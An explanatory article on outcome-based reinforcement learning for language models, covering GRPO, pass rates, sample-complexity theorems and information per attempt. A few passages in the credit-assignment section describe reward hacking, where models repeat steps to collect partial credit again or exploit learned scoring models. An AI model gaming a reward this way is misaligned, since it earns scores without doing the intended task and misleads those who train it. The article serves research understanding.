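# Outcome-based reinforcement learning when there are very many possible actions or deals

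## Learning from a checked outcome, and why the number of options matters

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program by scoring what it does and adjusting it so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more likely. In outcome-based reinforcement learning, the program receives a single score at the end of each attempt. That score depends only on the result, such as whether a proof verifies, whether software passes its tests, or what price two bargainers agreed on.

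One problem from the 2025 AIME, an American mathematics competition for high-school students, is to count the ordered pairs (x, y) of whole numbers from −100 to 100 that satisfy 12x² − xy − 6y² = 0. The answer is 117. A language model, a program that writes text one small piece at a time, produces about a page of algebra and ends with a number. A short rule compares that number with 117 and returns 1 for a match and 0 for anything else. Because the rule checks only the final number, a model that guesses 117 gets 1, while a model that factors the equation correctly but counts the pair (0, 0) twice answers 118 and gets 0, the same score as if it had written nonsense.

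An *attempt* is one complete run from the problem to a scored result. The *checker* is the rule that decides whether the result counts as a success, and the *outcome reward* is the 1 or 0 it returns. The model chooses what to write according to its *policy* π, which assigns a probability π(y | x) to every possible answer y to a problem x. In the older theory, an agent finds itself in a state and picks an action. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) treats the problem as the state and the whole written answer as the action. The *pass rate* p is the probability that one attempt at a given problem succeeds.

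Researchers call this arrangement reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, or RLVR. The company DeepSeek used it to train a reasoning model. The model had to put its final answer in a fixed place, such as a box, so that a rule could find and check it (*DeepSeek-R1*, 2025).

### From a score to a change in the policy

The aim of training is to raise the average reward, J. Policy gradient methods do this by repeatedly nudging the model's parameters, the millions or billions of internal numbers that fix its probabilities, in the direction that raises J fastest:

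∇J = E[ r(x, y) · ∇ log π(y | x) ]

Here r(x, y) is the reward for answer y to problem x, and ∇ log π(y | x) is the direction of parameter change that makes that answer more probable. E is the average over problems and over answers sampled from the policy. An answer with reward 1 therefore shifts the parameters to make it more probable, and an answer with reward 0 contributes nothing. The training program estimates the average from a batch of sampled answers. With right-or-wrong rewards, that estimate is zero unless the batch contains a correct answer. *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) begins its analysis with this point.

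The number of possible answers appears nowhere in the formula. It matters only through its effect on what the policy happens to sample.

Estimates made this way are noisy. The usual remedy, which Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues (2024), in *Back to Basics*, describe, is to subtract a baseline from each reward, for instance the running average of past rewards. This reduces the noise without biasing the estimate. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which DeepSeek introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024), takes its baseline from several attempts at the same problem. The program samples a group of answers, scores them all, and gives attempt i the *advantage*

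Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

The advantage then replaces the raw reward. Every token (a word or a piece of one) in the answer receives the same advantage, so a successful answer's bad lines become more likely along with its good ones. The full method also limits how far a single update can move the policy and penalises drift from a reference model.

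Suppose a group has eight attempts and one of them succeeds. The mean reward is 0.125 and the standard deviation about 0.33, so the success gets an advantage of about +2.65 and each failure about −0.38. If four succeed, each success gets +1 and each failure −1. If all eight fail or all eight succeed, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero.

### Eight attempts at one problem

A group teaches something only when its results are mixed. For N attempts at pass rate p, the probability of a mixed group is 1 − p^N − (1 − p)^N, the expression that Plyusov, Gorbatovski and colleagues (2026), in *F-GRPO*, use in their study of group size. With eight attempts it gives:

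| Pass rate | All eight fail | All eight succeed | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 99.2% | almost never | 0.8% |
| 1% | 92.3% | almost never | 7.7% |
| 10% | 43.0% | almost never | 57.0% |
| 50% | 0.4% | 0.4% | 99.2% |
| 99.9% | almost never | 99.2% | 0.8% |

At a pass rate of 1 in 1,000, about 99.2% of groups contain no success, and the computation spent on them produces no learning signal. At 50%, fewer than 1% of groups are all successes or all failures. Larger groups help only a little when successes are rare. DeepSeek sampled 64 answers per question in the *DeepSeekMath* experiments, and at a pass rate of 1 in 1,000 a group of 64 still has a 93.8% chance of containing no success. Changing the group size doesn't change the average of one success per thousand attempts.

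When nearly every attempt in a group fails, the whole update depends on the rare success, which may have been a lucky guess. *From Self-Distillation to Self-Practice* (2026) makes this point about tasks with pass rates near zero, where the gradient estimate has its lowest signal-to-noise ratio. Conditions are best at intermediate pass rates. The variance of a right-or-wrong reward is p(1 − p), where p is the pass rate, and it peaks at p = 0.5. According to the analysis in *Spend Your Rollouts Where It Counts* (2026), GRPO's updates are also largest there.

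Groups with no success can make up most of a training run, at least early on. In one experiment in *Target Policy Optimization* (2026), roughly 90% of groups failed entirely at the start, and the share fell as the policy improved. In this favourable case, the few mixed groups raise the pass rate, which makes more groups mixed and speeds up learning. *Selective Rollout* (2026) describes two existing methods for reducing the waste from uniform groups. DAPO throws out uniform groups after sampling and fills their places with new problems, while GRESO uses results from earlier passes through the data to predict which problems will produce uniform groups and skips them. Both methods direct computation to problems of medium difficulty, but they don't produce a first success on a problem that the model never solves.

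### Why the size of the space does not settle the matter

The *action space* is the set of everything the learner could do or answer, either at one decision point or over a whole attempt. When a language model chooses its next token, the action space is its entire vocabulary, which is about 128,000 tokens for Meta's Llama 3, according to the survey *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026). Over a whole attempt, the choices multiply, so a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens gives 100,000^1,000 = 10^5000 possible answers of 1,000 tokens. The number of possible contracts grows in the same way. Ten terms with five options each allow 9,765,625 different deals, and adding an eleventh such term multiplies that by five.

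The number of options in a task depends on what one counts. The AIME problem has 10^5000 options if we count the token sequences a learner could write, and a learner that picked tokens uniformly at random would in practice never solve it. The problem has only 1,000 options if we count final answers, which in that competition are whole numbers from 0 to 999. A program that skipped the algebra and guessed among them at random would have a pass rate of 1 in 1,000.

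Real language models spread their probability very unevenly across possible tokens. Before reinforcement learning begins, the *starting model* has learned from a vast amount of text which continuations are plausible. Ahmadian and colleagues measured this in an older Llama model with a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens. After the first token of an answer, about 60% of the probability at each step fell on the most likely token and more than 90% on the 16 most likely. They used this finding to explain an apparent contradiction with earlier studies, which had reported that simple policy gradients fail in action spaces as large as language. Those studies had started from random or weak models.

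Yang, Li and Holtzman (2025), in *LLM Probability Concentration*, express the same concentration as a branching factor, the effective number of choices per token (formally, the exponential of the average entropy per token). For six models answering science and mathematics questions, it was between 1.23 and 1.35. The sampling settings cut off unlikely tokens, so these figures understate the breadth of the full distribution. Over 1,000 tokens, even these factors compound to between about 10^90 and 10^130 effective answers, which is a tiny fraction of 10^5000 but still far too many to go through one by one.

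The learner's success rate depends on the total probability of answers that pass, so concentration alone is not enough either. Thousands of wordings of a correct derivation all end in 117, and if together they have 5% of the probability, the learner will succeed about once every twenty attempts. A model that concentrates just as tightly on a mistaken method will never succeed.

Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, tested this by keeping the task the same and varying the models' initial chance of success. Models were rewarded only for producing one exact film quotation in full. The researchers first trained some copies of each model on the quotation and left others unmodified, then ran the same reinforcement learning on all of them.

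| Model | Pass rate before | Pass rate after |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, prepared | 42.8% | 100.0% |
| Qwen3-8B, unmodified | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| Qwen3-1.7B, prepared | 14.04% | 98.7% |
| Qwen3-1.7B, unmodified | 0.48% | 10.0% |
| Qwen2-7B, unmodified | 3.52% | 99.9% |

Within each pair, the vocabulary, target and nominal number of possible outputs are identical, yet the results range from complete success to none. Comparisons between different models are weaker evidence because the models differ in more than their starting odds. The table also doesn't establish a threshold for success. Clay and colleagues count the unmodified Qwen3-1.7B as a failure, but its pass rate rose about twentyfold, and a longer run might have raised it further. Where the pass rate was zero, however, more training of the same kind would have no successes to reinforce.

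A large space still matters because it makes a low pass rate likely when the starting model doesn't already favor promising options. It is therefore a reason to measure the pass rate directly.

### Searching and learning

A low pass rate is less of an obstacle to someone who needs only one success. The probability that at least one of k independent attempts passes is called pass@k:

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

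If each independent attempt succeeds with probability p = 0.001, the chance of at least one success in k = 1,000 attempts is about 63%. The first success takes 1/p = 1,000 attempts on average, and a 95% chance of at least one success requires about 3,000.

*Search* means drawing many attempts and keeping those that pass. In its simplest form, best-of-N sampling, the checker selects among the attempts and the policy does not change. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Coverage Principle* that best-of-N sampling succeeds when the model puts enough probability on good answers, a property called coverage, and fails when it does not. *Learning* changes the policy so that the next attempt is more likely to pass.

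Search has to make its thousand attempts again for every new problem, and it needs a checker each time. Learning makes its attempts during training, after which the model may answer in one attempt without a checker. For a mathematician who wants a single counterexample, a pass rate of one in a million may be good enough if each attempt takes little compute, and the program doesn't need to improve afterwards. But that rate is far too low for a company that wants a model to handle new problems all day. Many systems combine the two methods by searching for successes and then training on them. Both methods still depend partly on how likely the starting model is to succeed. *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?* (2025) proves, within its framework, a minimum running time that depends on the starting model's coverage.

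Learning carries a risk that best-of-N sampling does not, because each update changes the policy that generates the next attempts. Huang and colleagues constructed a case in which the best answer starts with a probability of at least one in six, yet plain policy gradient training drives that probability down to an exponentially small value while the average reward rises. Recovery then takes exponentially many steps. This cannot happen under exact updates on a single problem with a strict right-or-wrong reward, because the average reward is the pass rate. It can happen when results earn graded scores, as prices and contracts do, because training can shift probability from the best answer to a decent one. Their remedy is to keep the policy close to a reference model and periodically reset that reference to the latest policy, which limits how far the policy moves between resets.

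### Finding the first success, and knowing what earned it

*Exploration* means trying actions that the current policy does not already favour. A learner needs it when its pass rate is zero, but an outcome reward then gives no information about which actions to try. *Credit assignment* means working out which steps of an attempt caused its result. GRPO with an outcome reward does very little of this, since it gives every token in an attempt the same advantage and relies on averaging over many attempts to separate useful steps from useless ones.

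A *process reward* addresses both difficulties by scoring individual steps. Clay and colleagues tried one on the AIME problem about ordered pairs. Training with the right-or-wrong reward raised their model's pass rate from 3.9% to 10.2%. They then had a second language model check each solution for five milestones, such as setting up the factorisation and subtracting the double-counted origin. Later milestones earned more, and the near miss 118 earned 0.6. With this graded reward, the pass rate reached 92.2%. However, the researchers knew the solution in advance and built the scoring around a single problem, which is seldom possible for tasks that people need solved.

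Partial credit also gives the learner more ways to collect reward without completing the task. In the same experiment, researchers first trained a version of the model away from the correct answer, 117. Its average reward then rose to about 0.6, but it never answered 117. The scheme gives a reward of exactly 0.6 for reaching all five milestones or for answering 118. Clay and colleagues interpret the rise as real progress on the intermediate steps, and it may well be. They had also added a penalty for repeating early steps, because models trained under such schemes often repeat a step to collect its credit again.

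That repetition is a form of *reward hacking*, which means earning the reward without accomplishing what its designers meant it to measure. DeepSeek found learned scoring models vulnerable to this during large-scale runs, so it used fixed rules for its reasoning training instead. A fixed rule is harder to exploit, though the one in the AIME example still gives full reward for a lucky guess.

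## The combination lock: what can be proved about outcome-only reward

A combination lock with ten dials of ten digits has ten billion (10^10) possible codes. Suppose it opens when all ten digits are right and otherwise gives no sign. Someone who knows nothing about the code needs ten billion tries in the worst case and about five billion on average. If each dial clicks when it reaches the right digit, the same person can set the dials one at a time, with at most ten tries for each, and open the lock within 100 tries.

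The silent lock gives an outcome reward and the clicking lock gives a process reward, but the timing of the score explains only part of why the silent lock is harder to open. A counting lock, which displays the number of right digits after each complete attempt, also gives a single score at the end. A person can start from any code, change one dial at a time and see whether the count rises or falls. This takes at most 91 tries, one for the starting code and up to nine for each of the ten dials. The silent lock is so much harder because it gives the same reward for nine right digits as for none.

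Prior knowledge also helps. If a learner picks the right digit on each dial with a fixed probability, independently of the other dials, the chance that a full attempt opens the lock is that probability raised to the tenth power.

| Chance of the right digit on each dial | Chance that one attempt opens the lock | Average attempts, silent lock | Average dial settings, clicking lock |
|---|---|---|---|
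| 10% (blind guessing) | 1 in 10 billion | 10 billion | 100 |
| 50% | 1 in 1,024 | 1,024 | 20 |
| 90% | 35% | 2.9 | 11 |

The averages are for a learner that draws afresh each time and may repeat a code. The number of codes is the same in every row. Length still matters, because at 90% per dial a silent lock with 100 dials would open only once in about 38,000 attempts. A single weak dial also matters. If the learner picks the right digit 90% of the time on nine dials but only once in 1,000 draws on the tenth, the lock opens about once in 2,600 attempts.

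For a language model, the starting model supplies these probabilities. The lock analogy is incomplete because a lock has one code, and nothing remains to learn after the first success. Most of the theorems below concern a learner that must find a rule for choosing actions, often one that works on problems it has not seen.

### When a learner can explore with outcome scores

Chen, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning*, asked when a learner that chooses its own attempts can manage with one score per attempt. They assume that the score is, on average, the sum of hidden rewards for the individual steps. Their answer depends on a quantity called *coverability*. Write d_h^π(s, a) for the probability that policy π is in situation s at step h and takes action a there. Then coverability is

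C = min over μ of [ max over π, h, s, a of d_h^π(s, a) / μ_h(s, a) ]

Here μ_h is a fixed probability distribution over situations and actions at step h. C is the smallest number for which we can choose μ_h so that no policy reaches any pair of situation and action with more than C times the probability μ_h gives it. C is small when all the policies under consideration pass through much the same situations, and large when each policy leads to different ones.

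The theorem is that roughly C·H³/ε² attempts are enough to come within ε of the best policy, where H is the number of steps and a further factor reflects the complexity of the functions the learner fits. The learner guesses the hidden step rewards together with the future value of each situation. It picks the most optimistic pair of guesses consistent with past scores, acts on it, and adds the result to its data. Chen, Jia and colleagues show that a learner that instead fits the step rewards first and the values afterwards can get stuck making attempts that yield no new information, and may then never find a good policy.

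On the counting lock, the situation is which dial comes next. Each step has ten possible actions, so an even mix of them gives C = 10. On the silent lock, no sum of separate dial rewards can express "all ten right" unless the situation includes the digits dialled so far. The last dial then has 10^10 combinations of situation and action. For each one, some policy reaches it with certainty, so C = 10^10. The guarantee is loose even on the counting lock. For ε = 0.1, the formula gives a million attempts before its other factors are included, compared with 91 for the simple procedure. But the guarantee also covers noisy scores and environments whose behaviour the learner doesn't know in advance.

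Text generation is a deterministic environment, because adding a given token to a text always produces the same longer text. The paper offers a simpler algorithm with weaker assumptions for such environments. But the coverability C is astronomically large if every conceivable policy counts, because the situation is the whole text so far, as on the silent lock. C is small only for a restricted set of policies. For example, if no policy in the set gives any partial answer more than 100 times the probability that the starting model gives it, then C is at most 100. The theorem also assumes that the learner's function classes contain the true values and step rewards, which nobody can verify for a real network, and its optimistic search is very different from what GRPO does.

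When C is small, learning from outcome scores takes only about H times as many attempts as learning from step-by-step rewards. The same paper proves that the gap can otherwise be exponential, even in a two-step task whose dynamics the learner knows. In its example, the rewards depend on d hidden numbers. With a reward after each step, about d²/ε² attempts are enough. With only the total, every algorithm needs exponentially many attempts in d. Doubling d therefore quadruples the first number and roughly squares the second. The outcome-only version is as hard as a known problem in which all actions earn the same reward except the few close to one hidden direction.

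### Totals and verdicts

The learner sees a total in the counting lock and a verdict in the silent lock. *Reinforcement Learning with Segment Feedback* (Du, Winnicki and colleagues, 2025) analyses how this difference affects *regret*, the reward lost during training compared with always following the best policy. An attempt of H steps is divided into m equal segments, and the learner gets feedback after each one. With m = 1 this is an outcome reward, and with m = H the learner gets feedback after every step. Under sum feedback, the learner sees the segment's total reward plus some noise. Under binary feedback, it sees a thumbs-up with probability 1/(1 + e^(−x)), where x is the segment's total reward, and a thumbs-down otherwise.

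With sum feedback, dividing each attempt into more segments hardly helps. Over K attempts, regret grows like √(HK) regardless of the number of segments m, and a lower bound shows that no algorithm can do much better. More segments give more observations, but each covers a smaller part of the attempt, and the learner only needs to estimate totals for whole attempts.

With binary feedback, the regret bound contains the factor exp(H·r/2m), where H is the number of steps, m is the number of segments, and r is the largest possible reward for one step. The lower bound shows that nearly all of this factor is unavoidable. In the experiments (H = 100, r = 0.5), the factor is about 72 billion when feedback comes only once, at the end, and about 3.5 with 20 segments. The simulated regret fell steeply as the number of segments rose.

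This happens because the thumbs-up curve is almost flat at its ends. An attempt worth 20 points gets a thumbs-down about twice in a billion times, and one worth 19 points about six times in a billion, so telling them apart would take billions of attempts. If each attempt is split into 20 segments, the segments are worth 1 point each in the first and 0.95 in the second. They get a thumbs-up 73.1% and 72.1% of the time, and a couple of thousand attempts of each kind are enough to tell them apart.

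This model fits a human rater better than a program that checks proofs. The learner's goal is the highest total, and the verdicts are only evidence about that total, whereas for a proof the verdict is itself the goal. *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?* (Ren and Xie, 2026) covers both cases for *offline* learning, in which the learner has a fixed record of past attempts and cannot try anything new. If the goal and the score are both totals, about H⁴/ε² recorded attempts are necessary and, up to a coverage factor and logarithms, sufficient. That is one factor of H more than with step rewards. The lower bound holds even with only two actions and fully predictable dynamics, so the extra factor comes from seeing only the sum of the H rewards. Doubling the length of the task multiplies the data requirement by 16, which is a large increase but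 not a prohibitive one.

If an attempt is rewarded only when all H steps succeed, an offline learner may need on the order of 2^H recorded attempts to achieve anything useful, even when the record covers every individual action well. For example, a combination lock might have H dials with two digits each and give no feedback until the whole code is right. In a record of random attempts, each correct digit appears half the time, but the complete code appears only about once in 2^H attempts. With 50 dials, that is about once in 10^15.

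Real tasks lie between these extremes. A long proof fails if one essential step fails, but someone writing software can often repair an early mistake later. Ren and Xie identify conditions under which the number of samples needed becomes polynomial again. Roughly, differences between step results must still show in the final score after the scoring rule combines them.

### The base model barrier

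Companies don't use any of these algorithms to train language models. *Post-Training with Policy Gradients* (Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu, 2026) analyses simple policy gradient methods that draw on a starting model. In its setting, each problem has exactly one correct answer, a sequence of N tokens with k options for each. The model scores the options with a linear function of fixed features, and some choice of weights scores the right token above every wrong one by a margin γ. A *reward query* is one answer submitted to the checker.

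Suppose the starting model gives the correct answer with probability at least α on some group of problems. A variant of policy gradient then brings the error on those problems down to ε with about

(1/α + 1/ε) / γ²

reward queries. The term 1/α is the familiar wait for a first success. On a silent lock it is about 3 for a learner at 90% per dial and about 1,000 for one at 50%.

The barrier appears when the aim is a low average error over all problems, including those that the starting model cannot solve. The number of queries must then grow in proportion to one divided by the *likelihood quantile* at level ε, which is roughly the success probability that the starting model reaches on all but the worst fraction ε of problems. Suppose a model faces many different locks, opens 95% of them with probability 0.35 each, and does no better than blind guessing on the other 5%. To get the average error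 down to 10%, it can ignore the hard locks, and one divided by the quantile is about 3. To get down to 1%, it has to open most of the hard locks too, and the value rises to ten billion. In general it can reach k^N.

Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu prove that, in the worst case, no method of using outcome rewards avoids this. More pre-training does not provide an intermediate solution either. With too few labelled examples to reach error ε directly, no pre-training method can guarantee a better likelihood quantile than blind guessing. With somewhat more examples, ordinary pre-training reaches error ε without reinforcement learning.

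With process rewards, the learner can check after each token whether the answer is right so far, and the worst-case term falls from k^N to about N·k. For ten dials of ten digits, it falls from ten billion to 100. The starting model then only needs a reasonable chance of producing the next correct token when everything before it is correct. The paper also reports a small simulation with answers of 128 tokens and 32 options per token. On 4 of the 32 groups of problems, the pre-trained model's chance of a correct answer was below 10^−12. Training with outcome rewards on about four million attempts left that chance at zero, while process rewards raised it.

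Several of these assumptions fail for real language models. Most mathematics problems have many valid derivations, so α is their combined probability. Networks also adjust their features during training. The theorem's process reward is always correct, whereas in practice someone has to build one. The survey *High-Dimensional Statistics* (2026) describes extending such results to group-based methods, such as GRPO, as largely open.

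*Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?* points to an exploration method that needs only about d²/ε² reward queries, however rarely the starting model produces good answers. This is compatible with the combination-lock result because the guarantee covers rewards that are a linear function of d known features of the answer. Under this assumption, the score of a bad answer gives a lot of information about good ones, whereas a checker that returns 0 for every wrong code gives almost none. Even with linear rewards, the paper's coverage-dependent minimum running time still applies.

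### What a final check can teach about the steps

The barrier comes from a worst case in which learning on easy problems doesn't help with hard ones. *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* (Ran-Milo, Alexander and colleagues, 2026) studies a task where it does help. The input lists the links of two separate chains in any order and names a starting point, and the model has to name the end of the chain containing that point. The model writes one point after another until it writes an end point, and it earns a reward of 1 if that is the right end. Assuming a standard conjecture about computational complexity, no transformer of fixed depth can solve the task in a single step, so the model needs intermediate steps that earn no reward themselves.

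If enough training examples start close to the end of a chain, policy gradient training learns to follow the chain link by link in polynomial time. The learned rule also works from starting points farther away than any in training. Without such examples, the model's behaviour stays essentially unchanged even after exponentially long training. When the model starts one link from the end, the reward depends directly on whether it takes the next step correctly, and the same rule for taking a step works everywhere on the chain. The proof covers a one-layer transformer with simplified attention. In practice, it suggests including easy problems that require the same steps as the hard ones, though real tasks do not always have such easier versions.

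Barzilai, Wolf and Basri (2026), in *When Is Compositional Reasoning Learnable from Verifiable Rewards?*, give a more general condition. Their model already has a set of skills and has to learn which one to apply at each of S steps, with a check only on the final result. For each step and skill they define the *task-advantage ratio*:

ρ = P(success, if the model uses this skill here) / P(success, if it uses another skill here)

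The expected update is proportional to 1 − 1/ρ. Training therefore makes a skill more likely at a given step when ρ is above 1 and less likely when ρ is below 1, whether or not the skill is correct. Suppose the correct skill has a ratio of at least 1 + δ at every step, every wrong skill has a ratio below 1, and this remains true throughout training. Then training finds the correct sequence, and the number of updates it needs grows only with the square of S. That number also grows as δ shrinks and as the correct skills become rarer in the starting model.

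The theorem is about the number of updates, and the procedure behind it keeps drawing attempts until it has successes to learn from. On the silent lock, a wrong digit on any dial makes success impossible, so the ratio for each right digit is infinite, which is the best possible value. A blind learner would therefore need few updates, but each success would take ten billion attempts.

Parity problems have the opposite difficulty. The input is a row of d values, each +1 or −1, and the answer is the product of the values at some hidden positions. The learner goes along the row and decides at each position whether to include the value. Any wrong selection still gives the right product for half of all inputs, so the pass rate starts at about 50%, which would normally be ideal for GRPO. But a correct decision at one position helps only if all the other decisions are correct too. For a learner that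 starts by choosing at random, δ is 1/2^(d−1), or about 1 in 537 million for 30 positions. Learning therefore requires both a healthy pass rate and successes that are more common after correct steps than after wrong ones.

Barzilai and colleagues expect ordinary reasoning problems to be easier than parity, because a wrong step usually lowers the chance of a right answer without reducing it to zero. In their example, each wrong step multiplies the chance of success by a factor λ. With λ = 0.5, the correct skill has a ratio of at least 2 however long the task is. If the model initially chooses the correct skill half the time at each step, a ten-step attempt passes 5.6% of the time, compared with 0.1% on the silent lock. At 100 steps, it passes about once in three trillion attempts, so length still becomes a problem, but only on longer tasks. How to measure the ratio in a real language model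 is an open question.

A weak starting model can also settle on the wrong steps. In the smallest example, the prompt is 1 or 2 with equal probability and the model writes two digits. Writing 1 twice always passes, and writing 2 twice passes only when the prompt is 1. The model ignores the prompt and writes 1 with probability p for each digit. Choosing 1 first leads to success with probability p, and choosing 2 first with probability (1 − p)/2, so 1 has the advantage only if p is above one third. If p starts below one third, training converges to a model that always writes 2 and passes half the time. The pass rate rises during training, from about 34% to 50% if p starts at 0.3, so the reward curve alone would look like progress.

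### Many actions, few that matter

A silent lock with ten dials has ten billion settings, but if seven of the dials are dummies, a random setting has a 1 in 1,000 chance of opening it. *Greedy Is Enough* (Majumdar, 2026) studies a related problem, in which a software agent has a very large library of tools but only a few affect its results. Of the M actions available, k matter, and d numbers describe the current situation. The reward for an action is a linear function of those numbers plus noise, and the function is zero for irrelevant actions. The algorithm works from a record of past choices. It picks the action that best explains the variation in rewards, fits that action's effect, then repeats this on the variation that remains, stopping after k rounds.

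Under the paper's assumptions, this finds exactly the right actions from about k·d·log M recorded choices. With k = 5 and d = 10, that is about 580 choices for 100,000 actions and about 1,150 for ten billion, ignoring constant factors. The growth is logarithmic because some useless actions look useful by chance, and the evidence needed to rule them all out grows slowly with the number of useless actions.

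This result depends heavily on how often the useful actions appear in the data. The theorem assumes that each appears at least about d·log M times, which is 115 times in the smaller example. A learner that chose evenly among 100,000 actions would need about 11.5 million choices to try each one that often. Majumdar also proves that finding a single useful action among M can take a number of samples proportional to M. He attributes this to a lack of sparsity, but a problem with only one useful action is as sparse as possible. The two results differ in whether the data already favour the right actions.

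A language model that chooses tools by reading their descriptions may well satisfy that condition, since it would try a currency converter on a currency question long before it tried most of the library. But it may also overlook a useful tool whose description is poor, leaving too few trials of that tool in the record for the algorithm to detect its value. The theorem also assumes single choices, each with its own reward. An agent that calls twenty tools in a row and gets one reward at the end faces the silent lock's problem, even if only a few of the tools matter.

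## How much a model learns from one pass-or-fail result

A *bit* is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. Identifying one code among ten billion takes log₂(10^10), or about 33 bits, so about 33 questions that each ruled out half of the remaining codes would be enough to find the code for the silent lock. Each attempt to open the lock also gives a yes-or-no answer, but finding the code this way takes billions of attempts because almost every answer is a predictable "no".

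### Bits per token and bits per attempt

Toby Ord, a researcher at the University of Oxford, applied this kind of calculation to language models in the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025). In *pretraining*, the stage before reinforcement learning, a model predicts the next token of a text and then sees the real one. Identifying one token from a vocabulary of 100,000 takes about 16 bits of information. This falls to about 11 bits once the model knows how common each token is, and falls further as it learns to use the context. Ord estimates about 3 bits per token for most of pretraining.

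A model that learns from a pass-or-fail result gets at most 1 bit of information, and only after writing a whole attempt. The first version of DeepSeek-R1 wrote about 12,000 tokens per AIME problem, and the May 2025 version wrote about 23,000. If a typical attempt is 10,000 tokens, the model gets at most 0.0001 bits per token, which is 30,000 times less than in pretraining. Ord guesses that agents doing long computer tasks use a million tokens per attempt, which would make it about three million times less.

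Ord's check on the figure of 3 bits per token is weaker than it looks. GPT-4 had about 10^12 parameters and about 10^13 tokens of training text, and Ord counts roughly 30 bits of storage per parameter, which gives 3 bits per token. But *LoRA Without Regret* (2025), by the AI company Thinking Machines, cites experiments in which networks stored only about 2 bits per parameter. If GPT-4 did the same, it could hold only about 0.2 bits per token. The gap would still be about 2,000-fold, so the main point holds.

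Thinking Machines also proves the one-bit ceiling for policy gradient methods. The update from one attempt is a direction of parameter change multiplied by the attempt's advantage. The model wrote the attempt itself, so the direction carries no news about what the checker rewards. Only the advantage does:

I(update; reward rule | training history) ≤ H(advantage)

Here I is the information the update carries about the reward rule, and H is the *entropy*, the average information in the advantage. A score with B possible levels therefore supplies at most log₂ B bits, regardless of the model's size or the attempt's length. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a forerunner of DeepSeek-R1, trained for 10,400 steps on 32 questions each, with 16 attempts per question. That makes 5.3 million attempts and at most 5.3 million bits, about two-thirds of a megabyte. The proof doesn't cover reinforcement learning algorithms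 that also train the model to predict what its environment will do next, because these can learn from each observation along the way.

### Rare successes carry little information

One bit per attempt is the best case. If an attempt passes with probability p, a pass carries −log₂ p bits and a failure −log₂(1 − p), so the average is

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

When the probability of passing, p, is 0.5, a pass-or-fail result carries 1 bit of information. When p = 0.001, a pass carries almost 10 bits but happens only once in a thousand attempts on average, while each failure carries about 0.0014 bits. The average per attempt is therefore 0.001 × 9.97 + 0.999 × 0.00144, or about 0.011 bits. The table compares this average with what a learner would gain from being shown the answer, assuming there is only one right answer.

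| Pass rate | Bits from one pass-or-fail result | Bits from seeing the answer | Attempts per bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 0.081 | 0.014 | 12 |
| 50% | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10% | 0.47 | 3.3 | 2.1 |
| 1% | 0.081 | 6.6 | 12 |
| 0.1% | 0.011 | 10.0 | 88 |
| 0.001% | 0.00018 | 16.6 | 5,500 |

The last row is a blind guess at one token out of 100,000. Above a pass rate of 50%, a pass-or-fail result gives more information than seeing the answer, but a weak learner starts far below that. Going from 0.001% to 10% takes four tenfold improvements. If each takes about the same amount of compute, as the power laws of pretraining suggest, the learner uses most of its compute at pass rates where results give it almost no information. Results also give little information when the pass rate is close to 100%. Ord points out that this makes training on tasks the model nearly always completes inefficient, though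 many practical uses need a model to succeed more than 99% of the time.

This is the argument for a *curriculum*, an ordering of problems that gets harder as the model improves. A batch can have an average pass rate of 50% and still provide no information, if the model always solves half of the problems and never solves the rest. However, a curriculum seems to affect training speed more than final quality. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025) compared training recipes in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* and found that the choice of curriculum mostly changed how much compute a model needed to approach its performance ceiling and hardly changed the ceiling.

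More attempts per problem can partly make up for a low pass rate. Cheng, Xie and colleagues (*IsoCompute Playbook*, 2026) classed mathematics problems as easy if the starting model solved them in 30% to 60% of attempts, and as hard if it solved them in at most 6.25%. On both sets, the best number of attempts per problem rose with the compute budget and then levelled off. The extra attempts turned up rare successes on the hard problems and made the model solve the easy ones more consistently.

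Self-play matches difficulty to ability without anyone having to choose the problems. A program that plays against a copy of itself wins about half of its decisive games, whether it is a beginner or a champion, so each of those results gives nearly one bit of information throughout training. This helps explain how AlphaZero, DeepMind's board-game program, could learn from self-play alone, without human games. Mathematics problems do not adjust to the solver's ability in this way.

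A learner may make little progress even when each attempt gives it a full bit of information. In the parity problems of the previous section, the pass rate is about 50% from the start, so each result gives about one bit, and a hidden set of positions among 30 takes only 30 bits to specify. A program that treated each result as a linear equation could work out the set from a little over 30 results, but a policy gradient learner can barely use the same information.

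### Why a few bits can be enough

Reinforcement learning nevertheless produces large gains quickly. In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained saved versions of OLMo-2, an open language model, on invented arithmetic word problems. A version from the end of pretraining started at 2.5% accuracy and gained 79.5 percentage points on average in 500 updates. A version from early in pretraining gained 0.4 points from the same training.

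One explanation is that the few bits in the reward all concern the task. A worked solution contains far more information, but much of it is about wording, layout and the order of harmless steps, and a model trained to predict every token has to learn that too. Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, describe how a reward separates the two. Only the features of an attempt that matter to success correlate with the reward, so over many fresh attempts their signal adds up while the rest cancels out.

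One study tested how much a model learns from pass-or-fail results by limiting how much the model could change. It froze the model and trained only a few numbers that steer it along fixed random directions. With 13 trained numbers, or 26 bytes, reinforcement learning raised a Qwen model with about 7 billion parameters from 76% to 91% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Supervised training on worked solutions, also with 13 numbers, reached 83%. With 120 numbers, reinforcement learning reached 95% and supervised training reached 84%.

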